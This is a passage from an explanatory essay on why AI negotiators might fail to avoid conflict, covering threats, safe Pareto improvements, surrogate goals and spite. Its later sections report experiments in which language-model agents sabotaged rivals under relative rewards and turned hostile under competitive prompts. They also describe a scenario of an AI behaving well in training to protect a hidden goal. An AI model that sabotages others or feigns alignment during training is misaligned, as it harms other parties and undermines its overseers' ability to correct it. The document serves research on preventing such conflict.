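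|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 10 | 40 | 2,200 |
| 75% | 1.25 | 75 | 4,125 |
| 85% | −1.25 | 0, because A makes no threats | 0 |

Destruction increases with the share of agents who refuse to pay, until that share passes the threshold and A stops making threats, which ends the destruction. A world where most agents refuse can therefore be much worse than one where nobody or almost everybody does.

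John Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) models threats very differently. Each player first declares what it will do if the talks fail. The players then make an efficient deal that splits the gain from not carrying out those threats equally, in the sense of Nash's bargaining solution. Suppose A threatens to attack, which would leave A with −5 and B with −50. Avoiding the attack saves them 55 in total, so each gains 27.5, and A ends up with 22.5 and B with −22.5. B pays A 22.5, and A never attacks.

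Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, show how a threat can affect a deal even in a game that looks symmetrical.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 1 | −1, −2 |
| **Bottom** | −2, −1 | 1, 2 |

If the first player chooses Top, it will be 1 ahead of the second whatever the second does. The second player has no comparable threat. When players can pay each other, Nash's solution divides the largest available total, 3, so that the difference between their shares equals this advantage. The first player gets 2 and the second gets 1, even though an equal split seems natural given that neither can guarantee itself more than 0.

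A threat is worth less if it is expensive to carry out. If attacking B cost A 25 instead of 5, B would pay only 12.5. Kohlberg and Neyman also consider a regulator who could block the output of a very large number of people. This power is worth a quarter of the output to the regulator, but only about 6 per cent if using it brings an expected punishment equal to half the loss.

In Nash's model, the players always reach a deal, so they never carry out their threats. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, add a small chance that either bargainer is a stubborn type following a fixed strategy. Rational bargainers then imitate stubborn ones, and each tries to outlast the other, carrying out its threat while it waits. As the chance of meeting a stubborn type approaches zero, both sides' payoffs approach those in Nash's model,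 so they lose almost nothing by waiting. This result supports the optimists if stubborn agents are rare and everyone knows how rare they are, but it gives them less support if 40 per cent of targets will never pay.

### Refusing every threat

Many people who expect advanced AIs to cooperate think these AIs will refuse to give in to threats. If everyone knows that a target never gives in, nobody gains by threatening it, so it loses nothing by refusing. For this reason, Yudkowsky's definition of an agent that others can't exploit rules out giving in to blackmail.

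The argument is strong when the threatener can see the target's policy before binding itself and takes that policy into account. If the threatener can tell which targets never give in, it will threaten only the others. Those others then have a good reason to start refusing too, and eventually the threatener has nobody left to threaten. AIs that can show each other their code might come close to meeting these conditions.

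If A can't tell the targets apart, refusing protects an individual target much less. When 40 per cent of targets refuse, one more refusal hardly changes A's calculation, but the target that refuses loses 50 instead of 20. The targets would all benefit if enough of them refused, yet each would rather leave it to the others. Refusing makes more sense when dealings are repeated. If A would otherwise come back for another 20 at least twice, a target does better to refuse once and lose 50 than to give in three times or more and lose at least 60. This reason to refuse doesn't apply in a single crisis that could destroy a state.

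A's beliefs about its targets can also matter more than their behavior. Suppose every target has resolved never to pay, but A thinks only half of them have. A expects to make 7.5 per threat, so it binds itself and then has to carry out every threat it makes. A would learn its mistake after a few failures, but a nuclear-armed state in A's position might not survive the first one.

A could also choose not to find out. A target refuses threats no matter how much it loses by refusing, because it hopes to influence what threateners do. A threatener can likewise bind itself regardless of the target's policy, because it hopes to make targets give in. In the comments on his post, DiGiovanni notes that an agent committed to a high demand can reason the same way as one committed to refusing it. Neither can be sure that the other will adapt.

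The two sides will also sometimes disagree about what counts as a threat. If B warns that it will fight unless it gets 40, it may think it is only defending itself, while A, which considers 36.7 fair, sees attempted extortion. If each has resolved never to give in to extortion, a policy meant to prevent conflict, they will end up fighting.

DiGiovanni nevertheless expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases. Aggressive demands are riskier than fair ones because fewer agents will accept them, and if the target of a threat refuses to give in, the threatener loses something too. These are good reasons to expect threats to be uncommon, but they do not show that every AI will be cautious, especially one whose values make it care little about the losses it risks.

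### When better promises do more harm

B will pay A only if it thinks A is likely enough to attack. If B puts the chance at 30 per cent, it expects to lose 15 by refusing and 20 by paying, so it refuses. A can foresee this and has no reason to make the threat. If B puts the chance above 40 per cent, it expects to lose less by paying. If a new technology lets A prove that its forces will attack any target that refuses, every target will give in except those that never pay. If 40 per cent of targets never pay, A goes from making no threats to gaining an average of 10 per threat, and it carries out 40 of every 100 threats.

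Kokotajlo thinks AIs could become much better than people at making commitments of this kind. Few people could bind themselves to a lifetime of revenge, but an AI might only have to alter its code. He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but had no way to make the threat binding. He adds that some AIs may be harder to retaliate against than people, and may care less about their reputations.

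Automation could also make threats cheaper to carry out. In general, a threat is profitable if the share of targets that refuse is below

payment / (payment + cost of carrying out the threat).

If A lost 1 instead of 5 from each attack, it would give up only if more than 95 per cent of targets refused. If other states punished attackers so that A lost 30 from each attack, it would give up if 40 per cent of targets refused.

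But A and B also need binding commitments for peace. In the two-year dispute, B could have bought off A's attack if it had been able to bind itself to next year's payment. Institutions might exploit the fact that a treaty, unlike a threat, needs the consent of both sides. A court or a jointly built AI could enforce only commitments that both A and B had signed, which would make their treaties more credible without helping either threaten the other. But an AI that can bind itself by rewriting its own code can commit to a threat without a court or anyone else's consent.

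## Could rivals agree in advance to soften failed bargaining?

A and B may be unable to stop their AIs from making incompatible demands, but they could agree beforehand on what happens if the AIs do. For example, they could agree that a failed negotiation leads to a lottery instead of a war. The lottery gives the whole strait to A with probability 0.6, which is A's chance of winning the war, and to B otherwise. War is worth 50 to A and 30 to B, while the lottery is worth 60 and 40 because it avoids the losses from fighting. The two governments don't have to agree on a fair split or predict what their AIs will demand, but they still need a way to hold the loser to the result.

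But AIs that expect a lottery instead of war when bargaining fails may bargain differently. Suppose B insists on 48, and A's AI would have accepted 52 to avoid a war. If it can get 60 on average from the lottery, it will refuse, and B will get 40 on average instead of 48. To protect B, A's AI has to bargain as if failure still meant war. Negotiations that would have succeeded then end the same way, and those that would have failed end better for both sides.

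A change of this kind is called a safe Pareto improvement (SPI). It alters how agents will play so that no player is worse off, no matter how they would have played without it.

### Fighting without armies

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea with two imaginary countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country leaves the decision to a delegate, who chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. A country with an army can invade one without, so both delegates will raise armies. It is harder to predict whether they will demand the desert.

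| | Both countries have armies | Neither country has an army |
|---|---|---|
| **Both demand the desert** | −5, −5 | 1, 1 |
| **Only Aliceland demands it** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Only Bobbesia demands it** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Neither demands it** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The countries could forbid their delegates to raise armies and tell them to treat a clash of demands as if it were still worth −5 to each side. The delegates would then face the same choices and payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands. But if both demand the desert, each country actually gets 1 instead of −5. Each country's instructions must apply only if the other gives matching ones, since otherwise either could gain by secretly arming.

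The argument assumes that delegates play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the moves. People don't always do this. For example, they sometimes coordinate on the option with the most striking name. Oesterheld and Conitzer exclude such cases by assuming that context doesn't affect the delegates' choices. They also assume that the delegates cannot make further binding commitments, which may not be true of AIs.

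Rivals who disagree about the odds of a war could replace the lottery with a simulation. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes AIs that honour the outcome of a simulated war instead of waging a real one, and mentions single combat between champions as a historical precedent. A substitute that still involves conflict can also be an improvement. In another of the agenda's examples, two agents are bargaining over the values of a future AI. One demands half the influence, and the other demands 80 per cent and threatens to set off a doomsday device if refused. They could agree that if their demands clash, each may try to seize power but neither will use the device.

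### Threats against something harmless

In the earlier threat example, A can program its forces to spend 5 on an attack that costs B 50, unless B pays 20. B could protect itself by giving its AI a surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats away from what B really values. The AI might care as much about stopping A from burning 5 of its own money as about stopping the attack. A could then threaten to burn the money instead, and B's AI would pay as often as before. When the AI refused, A would lose 5 and B would lose nothing.

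Suppose A threatens 100 such targets and 40 of them never pay. A still makes an average of 10 per threat, but the total destroyed falls from 2,200 to 200. A also has no reason to oppose the arrangement, which is an advantage over a policy of refusing all threats.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post.

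Both threats cost A 5 and work equally well, so A needs a reason to choose the harmless one. B's AI could treat the burning of 4.9 like an attack that costs A 5, so that A saves a little by switching. Alternatively, B's AI could give in slightly less often to real threats. But if A then ignored the surrogate goal, perhaps because A did not understand it, B's AI would respond to real threats differently from how B originally wanted.

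A surrogate goal also has to be credible. A knows that B's government loses nothing when A burns money, so A may suspect that B's AI won't concede anything to prevent it. A will keep making real threats if it can't inspect the AI's goals.

Timing matters for a similar reason. Suppose B's government first arranges for threats to be harmless, then decides how firmly its AI should resist them. It then has little to lose by choosing a very firm policy, and if A foresees this, A has no reason to cooperate. DiGiovanni suggests that an AI may need to adopt its surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments, so that it cares about the result when it decides how firmly to resist.

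### Can a language model have a surrogate goal?

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to build surrogate goals into agents based on language models. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a matching threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The ordinary threat is to spend money spreading rumours about the restaurant, and the matching threat is to burn the same amount. The aim was for an agent to give in to the money-burning threat as often as it would to the ordinary one.

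The researchers had to adjust the instructions before they could test anything. At first, some models seemed never to give in to threats, which would have made the test trivial. Others gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, about as often as to real ones.

The simplest method was to explain surrogate goals to the model and ask it to adopt one. Two other methods matched the desired behaviour much more closely. One was to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples, in this case examples of the right responses. The other split the task into three separate requests:

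1. The model decides whether the message contains a threat to burn money.
2. If it does, the model rewrites the message as the corresponding ordinary threat.
3. In a fresh conversation, the model responds to the rewritten message.

A model that knows the real threat is harmless might be less inclined to give in, so a model in a fresh conversation, which sees only an ordinary threat, makes the final decision.

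The researchers also looked for side effects, since an agent that wants to prevent money being burned might waste its principal's resources campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. They used 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, along with standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and truthfulness. The three-step method had the fewest side effects overall, because it changes the model's behaviour only when it detects a threat to burn money. The fine-tuning used GPT-3.5 in April 2024, so the exact results are weak evidence about current models. The experiment also didn't test whether a threatener would believe the agent, which may be the harder problem in practice.

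### Programs that renegotiate

Oesterheld and Conitzer's countries make no attempt to predict what their delegates will do. DiGiovanni and colleagues asked whether a safe Pareto improvement would also appeal to players who do have such beliefs and want the highest expected payoff. Their setting is a program game. Each program has a default, which is whatever the player would have submitted anyway, and a rule for replacing bad outcomes with better ones. It works as follows:

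1. It checks whether the other program can also renegotiate. If not, it follows its default.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both programs followed their defaults.
3. If that outcome is wasteful, it finds the better outcome that its own rule would put in its place.
4. If the other program's rule gives the same outcome, both carry it out. Otherwise, both follow their defaults.

In the Scheduling Game, two people lost their meeting because one assistant always picked Slot 1 and the other always picked Slot 2. Suppose both people keep those defaults but add a rule that they meet at Slot 3 if the picks clash. Each now gets 1 instead of nothing. If the second person's default had been to yield to the first, they would still meet at Slot 1 even with the rule, and the first person would still get 3.

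DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player can replace any program with a renegotiating version without lowering their expected payoff, provided the player is certain that nobody punishes renegotiation. This means that other programs treat the new version just as they would treat its default. The condition is easy to break by accident. The flexible program in the original Scheduling Game yields only to the exact text "always Slot 1". Adding a renegotiation rule changes that text, so the flexible program would stop yielding and the first person would lose a meeting worth 3.

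The players may also prefer different replacements. The first person might want to replace a clash with Slot 1 and the second with Slot 2, which recreates the original dispute. To avoid this, each program can list every outcome it would accept, and the list can depend on the other program. If the lists overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap, chosen so that no other outcome there is better for one player without being worse for the other.

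With this method, and with similar assumptions about punishment, each player is willing to list enough outcomes to guarantee both of them a minimum payoff. Each player's minimum is the worst payoff they could get in any efficient outcome. In the Scheduling Game, each person's minimum is 1, the payoff they get from Slot 3. In effect, no player ends up worse off than if they had conceded everything to the other.

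The value of this guarantee depends on how bad the conflict is. In the dispute over the strait, A's worst efficient outcome is to hand over the whole strait and get 0. If war lowers each side's payoff by 10, war is worth 50 to A and 30 to B, so the guarantee adds nothing. If war lowers each side's payoff by 200, it is worth −140 to A and −160 to B, and the guarantee raises both to at least 0. The guarantee therefore does not protect against a moderately wasteful war, but it could prevent most of the loss from a catastrophic one.

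### A softer landing can encourage risk

A fallback reduces the loss from standing firm, as does Yudkowsky's rule for agents with different ideas of fairness. If Slot 3 is the fallback and the first person is stubborn, the second person gets 1 whether or not they yield. If the first person turns out to be flexible, the second may get 3 by standing firm. If the second person stops yielding, a stubborn first person gets 1 from Slot 3 instead of 3 from Slot 1.

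The assumption about punishment rules this out. DiGiovanni defends it by arguing that a player can offer the fallback only to opponents who have not become more stubborn because of it. Opponents who raised their demands would lose the fallback, so they would have no reason to do so. He also accepts that the published version of the program offers the fallback too freely and needs reworking. Even a corrected version would require each side to verify how the other would have bargained without the offer.

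DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that their guarantee can't be made much stronger under the same assumptions. Even if the players renegotiate for many rounds and both gain in every round, they can finish barely above the minimum. This happens if each player offers only a little each time because it thinks the other will probably concede almost everything by the last round. In the Scheduling Game, two such players could end up with just over 1 each, although a coin toss between Slots 1 and 2 would give them an average of 2 each.

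### Token games

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) develops a method in which each side only has to check whether the other has kept a promise about visible actions. The players first promise what they will really do after each combination of moves in a token game. They then play the game, in which each secretly writes a move on paper and both reveal their papers together. The written moves do nothing by themselves, but they determine which promised actions the players are supposed to take.

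A later paper by Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, works through a version of Chicken. Players A and B can each dare or swerve. B can also concede, which gives A a payoff of 8 and B a payoff of 0 whatever A does. B always does better by swerving than by conceding, so B would normally never concede.

| Moves by A and B | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game |
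|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| A dares, B swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| A swerves, B dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The token game turns each payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5. This never lowers a payoff, because no payoff in the original four outcomes is above 5. It also halves every difference between payoffs, so the players' incentives stay the same. In both games, a player should dare only if the other's chance of swerving is above five sixths. Each player can therefore expect the other to play as before, and both gain even if they disagree about what would have happened.

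A and B produce the new payoffs by using the option that B would normally ignore. If A writes "dare" and B writes "swerve", B actually concedes and A pays B 3 out of the 8, so A ends up with 5 and B with 3. If both write "swerve", B concedes and A pays B 4. If both write "dare", they draw lots to decide whether to actually crash, with a probability of five in twelve, or swerve, which gives each an average of −2. The remedy keeps some real crashes so that daring stays as risky as before, relative to the other moves.

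### Burning money, paying rivals and selling the risk

Sauerberg and Oesterheld extend token games by letting players promise to destroy some of their own payoff, to pay each other, or to trade with an outsider.

Burning money can help the players reproduce the original pattern of incentives when the available outcomes don't fit it exactly. But if a two-player game has no safe improvement without burning, burning can make at most one player better off.

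Payments help much more often. The researchers generated 50,000 two-player games of each size, from three to nine moves per player, with every payoff drawn at random between 0 and 1. They checked how often each method could produce a safe Pareto improvement.

| Method | Games with a safe improvement | Both players can gain | Only one player can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving delegates different goals and fewer moves | 6.4% | 6.4% | 0% |
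| Token game | 9.0% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| Token game with burning | 10.6% | 8.0% | 2.6% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% | 33.0% |

Most of the improvement from payments comes from games in which only one player can gain. The other player loses nothing by agreeing but has no strong reason to agree. Payments also tend to make it harder to choose among the possible improvements, because they give the players more ways to divide the gains. Random payoffs don't resemble those of a military crisis, in which one outcome is usually far worse than the rest. The figures are therefore better for comparing methods than for predicting how often rivals could use them.

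Trading with an outsider works in almost any game that is not purely competitive. Suppose B can't concede in the game of Chicken. Every outcome except a crash now gives the players a total of 6, so payments between them can't produce a safe improvement. Instead, each player writes down a move, but both promise to swerve whatever they write. They then make payments that leave each with the payoff from the written moves. If both write "dare", each must end up with −9, so their total must fall from 6 to −18. They pay the difference of 24 to whoever holds a contract they sold to an outsider before the game.

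A buyer who expects each player to write "dare" one time in six will value the contract at 24 × 1/36, or two thirds. If the buyer pays that much, A and B each gain a third whatever happens. If the buyer's estimate is right, the players' expected total rises from about 5.33 to 6, the most the game allows. The players never crash, but if both write "dare" they still pay the full cost of a crash in money.

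The buyer must have no influence over the game, and the players must not learn the price until they have finished, since they could infer from it what the buyer expects. The players must also make no other commitments before the sale, because they could use them to make conflict more likely and so raise the price. Two firms might meet these conditions with a contract that a court would enforce. But two states would have to pay an outsider as much as they would have lost in a war, and it is hard to see who could enforce the payment.

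### Would capable AIs adopt these remedies unprompted?

This work is encouraging for optimists because agents don't need to share a standard of fairness to benefit from a safe Pareto improvement, and under the stated conditions they would want one for selfish reasons. DiGiovanni, whose research aims to prevent conflict between AIs, agrees that such remedies "will likely be used by default". But he doesn't think this is overwhelmingly likely, and he worries that AIs or their developers could rule them out before anyone has thought about them carefully.

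An AI might prevent such softening by binding itself to fight whenever a rival rejects its demand, with no exception for a lottery or a simulated war. A developer might also prevent it with a sensible-looking safety rule, such as one that forbids an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any humans. He thinks this would add little risk, though developers would have to make sure that a misaligned AI could not use it as an excuse to change its other values.

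An AI that expects failed bargaining to do less harm might also bargain more boldly, which could deter its rivals from accepting the remedy. For example, it might demand 60 per cent of a prize whether or not its rival accepts the remedy, when it would have demanded only 50 per cent had it known from the start that the rival would refuse. Researchers have not settled whether a rival should object to this. If it should, developers may have to plan for these remedies well before their AIs start to negotiate.

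The basic argument also shows only that a remedy beats the default, not that it beats every alternative. For example, B might prefer a surrogate goal to its current way of handling threats, but prefer a policy of never paying to both. Oesterheld has pointed out this problem himself. The renegotiation programs partly address it, because a player can add renegotiation to whichever program they would otherwise have chosen.

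There is little evidence about actual AI systems. In April 2026 DiGiovanni reported an informal impression that the models he had used were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), even with a lot of background material. Newer models may do better. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out plans to test whether models endorse commitments that would rule out SPIs, but the work is at an early stage.

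The strongest results also assume that rivals can read each other's programs, trust each other's commitments and expect no punishment for offering to renegotiate. Very advanced AIs may eventually meet these conditions, but less advanced ones may be able to start a war or make a binding threat before then. A remedy that rivals adopt after their AIs have made incompatible commitments may come too late.

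## What if an AI or its principal does not find conflict costly?

All the remedies so far assume that both sides want to avoid a war. For example, two AIs might replace a war with a lottery because each would lose 10 by fighting. But an AI might not mind its own losses much, or might value its rival's losses. Such conflict-seeking preferences make fighting more attractive relative to settlement, which narrows the bargaining range and can eliminate it.

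### How spite narrows the range

An agent is spiteful if it values another's losses for their own sake. In the dispute over the strait, suppose each AI values an outcome at its own side's payoff minus s times its rival's payoff. If s is 0.5, war is worth 50 − 0.5 × 30 = 35 to A's AI. A split of 55 to A and 45 to B is worth 55 − 0.5 × 45 = 32.5, so A's AI would rather fight than accept it.

| s for both AIs | Least that A's AI accepts | Most that B's AI lets A have | Width of the range |
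|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 54 | 66 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 56.7 | 63.3 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

Spite has the same effect on the range as cutting each side's cost of war from 10 to 10 × (1 − s)/(1 + s), which is 3.3 when s is 0.5. It therefore makes the other causes of war more dangerous. Suppose A thinks it has a 65 per cent chance of victory and B thinks it has a 45 per cent chance. Without spite, A wants at least 55 and B at least 35, so they can still make a deal. If s is 0.5, they want at least 61.7 and 41.7, which add up to more than the whole strait.

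If only A's AI is spiteful, with an s of 1, the range is still 60 to 70. The range disappears when the two sides' values of s multiply to more than 1, or when one side cares only about harming the other, which Clifton calls pure spite. A purely spiteful AI on A's side would make peace only if B got less than the 30 it expects from war, and B would refuse. No outcome is then better than war for both AIs, so more skill at finding deals would not help them. Clifton thinks such extremes are unlikely, but milder spite still leaves less room for a settlement.

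### Grudges and gambles

An unforgiving agent would rather punish its rival indefinitely than accept anything less than its preferred settlement. Suppose A's AI would rather fight than accept less than 65, and B's AI would rather fight than accept less than 40. These demands add up to 105, so they clash just as incompatible commitments do. But an AI that had adopted its demand as a bargaining tactic would still welcome a less destructive substitute for war, while an unforgiving AI might not.

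A taste for risk can also leave no division that both sides prefer to war. Suppose the value of a share rises with its square, so that half the strait is worth only a quarter as much as all of it. If the whole strait is worth 1 and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. A would need about 71 of the 100 units for certain to accept peace, and B about 55, so no division satisfies both. Both would still prefer a lottery with the same odds as the war, since it would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, but they would again need a way to hold the loser to the result.

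### How training could reward spite

Suppose developers train AIs in pairs and keep whichever scores higher. This training rewards an AI for taking an action that lowers its own score by 1 and its rival's by 3, because the AI gains 2 relative to its rival. If both AIs take the action, each scores 4 lower and their relative scores don't change. If developers instead scored each AI only on its own results, training would penalise the same action.

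In the game of Chicken, the outcome can depend heavily on whether AIs spread according to their own average payoffs or according to how far they outscore their opponents. Under the first rule, the type that always stands firm stops spreading once the yielding share of the population falls to two thirds. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) describes a model by Morgan and Steiglitz that uses the second rule. A firm AI gets 4 when a yielding one gets 2, and it never scores less than its opponent. The firm type therefore takes over completely, every meeting ends in a clash, and everyone gets nothing.

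Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton point out in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* that spite can also be advantageous by changing how others behave. If B's AI has an s of 1 and A knows it, A cannot demand more than 60, so B gets at least 40 instead of 30. This works only if A can tell that B's AI is spiteful. Making AIs easier to inspect helps with hidden information, but it could also make spite more advantageous.

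AIs that learn by imitating people might also learn spite from them. In experiments, people take revenge even on partners they know they will never meet again, when it cannot deter future harm to them. AIs could also learn to punish excessively. For example, two AIs might cooperate throughout training because each would punish a single betrayal for ever. Since neither betrays the other, the punishment never happens, so training doesn't discourage it.

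### Evidence from evolution

Clifton cites several evolutionary studies, starting with biologist W. D. Hamilton's 1970 work, to show that selection can favour spite. The review *The adaptive evolution of virulence* describes a classic example, in which bacteria make toxins to kill competing strains, sometimes dying in the process. Their relatives then face less competition. Toxin production peaks when a bacterium has both relatives and strangers nearby, because it needs relatives to benefit and strangers to kill. Macé and colleagues suggest that AIs trained in competing groups could develop a similar hostility to outsiders.

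Gardner and West show in *Spite and the scale of competition* that selection favours spite more when individuals compete mainly with their neighbours. The same should be true of AI training. If an AI is judged on its score relative to a single rival, it gains 2 points by giving up 1 point to take 3 from that rival. But if developers compare it with the average of 100 rivals, the same attack on one of them lowers that average by just 0.03, so the attacker falls behind by 0.97. *Prejudice driven spite* (2025) also found that spite became less common in larger populations when selection was strong. Head-to-head contests therefore seem the most likely to produce spite.

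Some behaviour that looks spiteful may be selfish. In *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) argue that earlier models of indiscriminate spite described harm that directly benefited the attacker. By that standard, an AI that harms its only rival to win is selfish. It may stop when harming others no longer helps it win, whereas an AI that has come to value the harm itself will continue. Relative scoring clearly rewards harmful behaviour, but it is less certain to produce AIs that value harm itself.

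### Are language models spiteful?

Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, gave pairs of language-model agents separate jobs on a shared system where each could sabotage the other. Sabotage was rare when an agent's reward depended only on its own results. When the reward depended on the difference between the two agents' results, some models often sabotaged their rivals, though only if the harmful action was on the list of options they saw. Two newer Claude models refused in all 100 of their runs. In one of the two simulated workplaces, agents mentioned the reward formula or their relative standing in their reasoning in 88 per cent of sabotage cases. These agents were harming their rivals to win, which is selfishness in Patel and colleagues' sense. The experiment did not test whether training on such rewards would make a model value the harm itself.

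Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, asked eight models to choose how many points they and a rival would receive. The options in one version correspond to different levels of spite:

| Option | Model's points | Rival's points | Best choice if s is |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5 | 7 | below 0.17 |
| **B** | 4 | 1 | between 0.17 and 0.67 |
| **C** | 2 | −2 | between 0.67 and 0.75 |
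| **D** | −1 | −6 | above 0.75 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing B, which could reflect mild spite or just a dislike of falling behind. Llama 4 Maverick switched to options that heavily penalised its rival, even when this lowered its own score. The prompts presented the game as a scored evaluation and told each model whether it was ahead or behind, so the models may have inferred that they were supposed to win.

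A competitive prompt can change how models behave. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) told models that a debate would have only one winner and that the losers would be removed from the platform. The models became more boastful and hostile, but less so when a neutral judge commented on the quality of their answers.

Other models seem indifferent to their rivals rather than spiteful. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) examined the choices two models, Muse and Qwen, made in games and inferred that they had almost no altruism. An AI like that has an s close to 0, so it would still want to avoid a costly war.

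Greater capability does not reliably make models more cooperative. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found cooperation rates from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent across 25 models. Capability benchmarks did not predict these rates. They depended on how each developer had trained its models, and could change sharply between versions.

### When the principal wants to fight

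If A's government gets a spiteful AI it did not want, intent alignment has failed, and better alignment should fix the problem. But if the government itself wants to fight, an aligned AI will help it fight.

*Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) explains why a leader might want a war that is bad for the country. A general may gain power from a victory, or a president may find it easier to win re-election during a war, while other people bear most of the losses. The paper defines a leader's political bias as the leader's share of the gains from war divided by the leader's share of what the country stands to lose. If neither leader is biased and both sides can make binding agreements, some payment will always prevent a war, but no payment will if the leaders are biased enough.

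Suppose A's leader ignores the 10 that war would cost the country. War is then worth 60 to the leader instead of 50, and the bargaining range narrows to 60–70. If the leader also expects a private gain of 12 from the war, perhaps in prestige, the leader will accept no less than 72 to keep the peace. B will concede at most 70, so no peaceful split is acceptable to both. An AI aligned with this leader could understand the situation perfectly and still go to war, although a 65–35 split would have been better for both countries.

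Bias can also make a leader more cautious than the country as a whole, for example when the leader would lose office after a defeat.

Citizens may even benefit from a leader who is keener on war than they are. In one of Jackson and Morelli's examples, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an equal chance of winning a war. Fighting costs each country 10, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. Each country loses 10 on average by fighting, so an unbiased leader would pay up to 10 to avoid war. A leader who counts gains three times as heavily as losses will attack unless the other side pays 10. A country with such a leader gains 10 if its rival's leader is unbiased, but if both countries have such leaders, they go to war.

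A government choosing how its AI should bargain faces the same temptation. It might build a spiteful AI to win concessions, without wanting the war that would follow if its rival did the same. Jackson and Morelli also show that countries may accept some risk of war when they choose a leader before they know how much a victor could seize. A government might likewise have to choose its AI's preferences long before it knows what crises the AI will face.

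### Could developers reduce spite without solving alignment?

If developers could make an AI less spiteful even when its other goals had gone wrong, they could reduce conflict without achieving intent alignment. An AI that wanted to fill the universe with staples would still be dangerous, but it would be easier to bargain with if it did not also value its rivals' losses. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* similarly says that it is better for a misaligned AI to be indifferent to people than malicious.

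Developers would not need to predict exactly what the AI would want. Someone watching early human evolution could hardly have predicted everything people now care about, but might have seen that people lived among both relatives and competitors and guessed that people would sometimes want to help or harm one another. Similarly, a developer can see that a training contest rewards harming rivals, and change the scoring, without knowing what other goals the AI will acquire.

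Macé and colleagues suggest several inexpensive changes of this kind. Developers could score AIs on their own results, replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills, and remove vengeful examples from human data. Macé and colleagues focus on preferences because an AI will generally try to preserve the ones it has, so an early change might last.

But the change may have to come very early. In one scenario Macé and colleagues consider, an AI first acquires crude motives, some of which later develop into a stable goal. Once it understands its training, it behaves well to protect that goal. Changing the rewards at that point would affect its behaviour but not the goal. Developers would therefore have to influence the early motives, and those motives would have to shape the final goal in a predictable way. Researchers don't yet know whether either is possible.

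Alternatively, the order of events in training may matter little, and the AI's goal may depend mainly on what training rewards overall. Making those rewards less competitive could then reduce spite, unless training tends to produce AIs that only pretend to share the training objective.

Spite could also come from training that involves no rivals. According to the Center's agenda, models have sometimes turned malicious after further training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, or after learning to cheat on their tasks. The Center suspects that models learn bundles of related traits from human writing, so encouraging one trait can bring out others. *A Case for Model Persona Research* (Warncke, Riché and Tan, 2025) describes work on how such malicious personas arise and how to prevent them. If the Center is right, developers may be able to shift an AI's character broadly, but removing competitive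 training would not be enough to prevent spite.

Developers who remove spite from an AI must also avoid removing its willingness to punish broken treaties. B may want its AI to punish A for breaking a treaty so that A will keep the next one, and a test for spite would have to distinguish this aim from a desire to harm A. Macé and colleagues say that such tests still need to be developed.

Finally, a less spiteful AI may get worse deals. If A knows that s has fallen from 1 to 0 for B's AI, the most A can demand rises from 60 to 70. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, because rivals may not know how spiteful an AI is or may have already fixed their demands. They add that if B's AI is misaligned anyway, people need not worry about its weaker bargaining position. But a government that expects its own AI to be aligned, and expects rivals to inspect it, would have a reason to leave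 some spite in.

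## Does making each AI faithful to its principal remove the danger?

Suppose neither government wants a war over the strait, and each has an AI that tries only to do what its government wants. Some researchers think this would prevent nearly every war that the governments would not approve of, because a faithful AI would see such a war coming and warn its government. Others think two faithful AIs could still start one if they lacked skill in dealing with each other and nobody consulted the governments in time.

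### A faithful delegate is not a generous one

Dafoe's distinction between cooperative skill and kindness matters most when an AI acts for somebody else. Governments and companies will want a negotiator that is faithful to them rather than generous to the other side.

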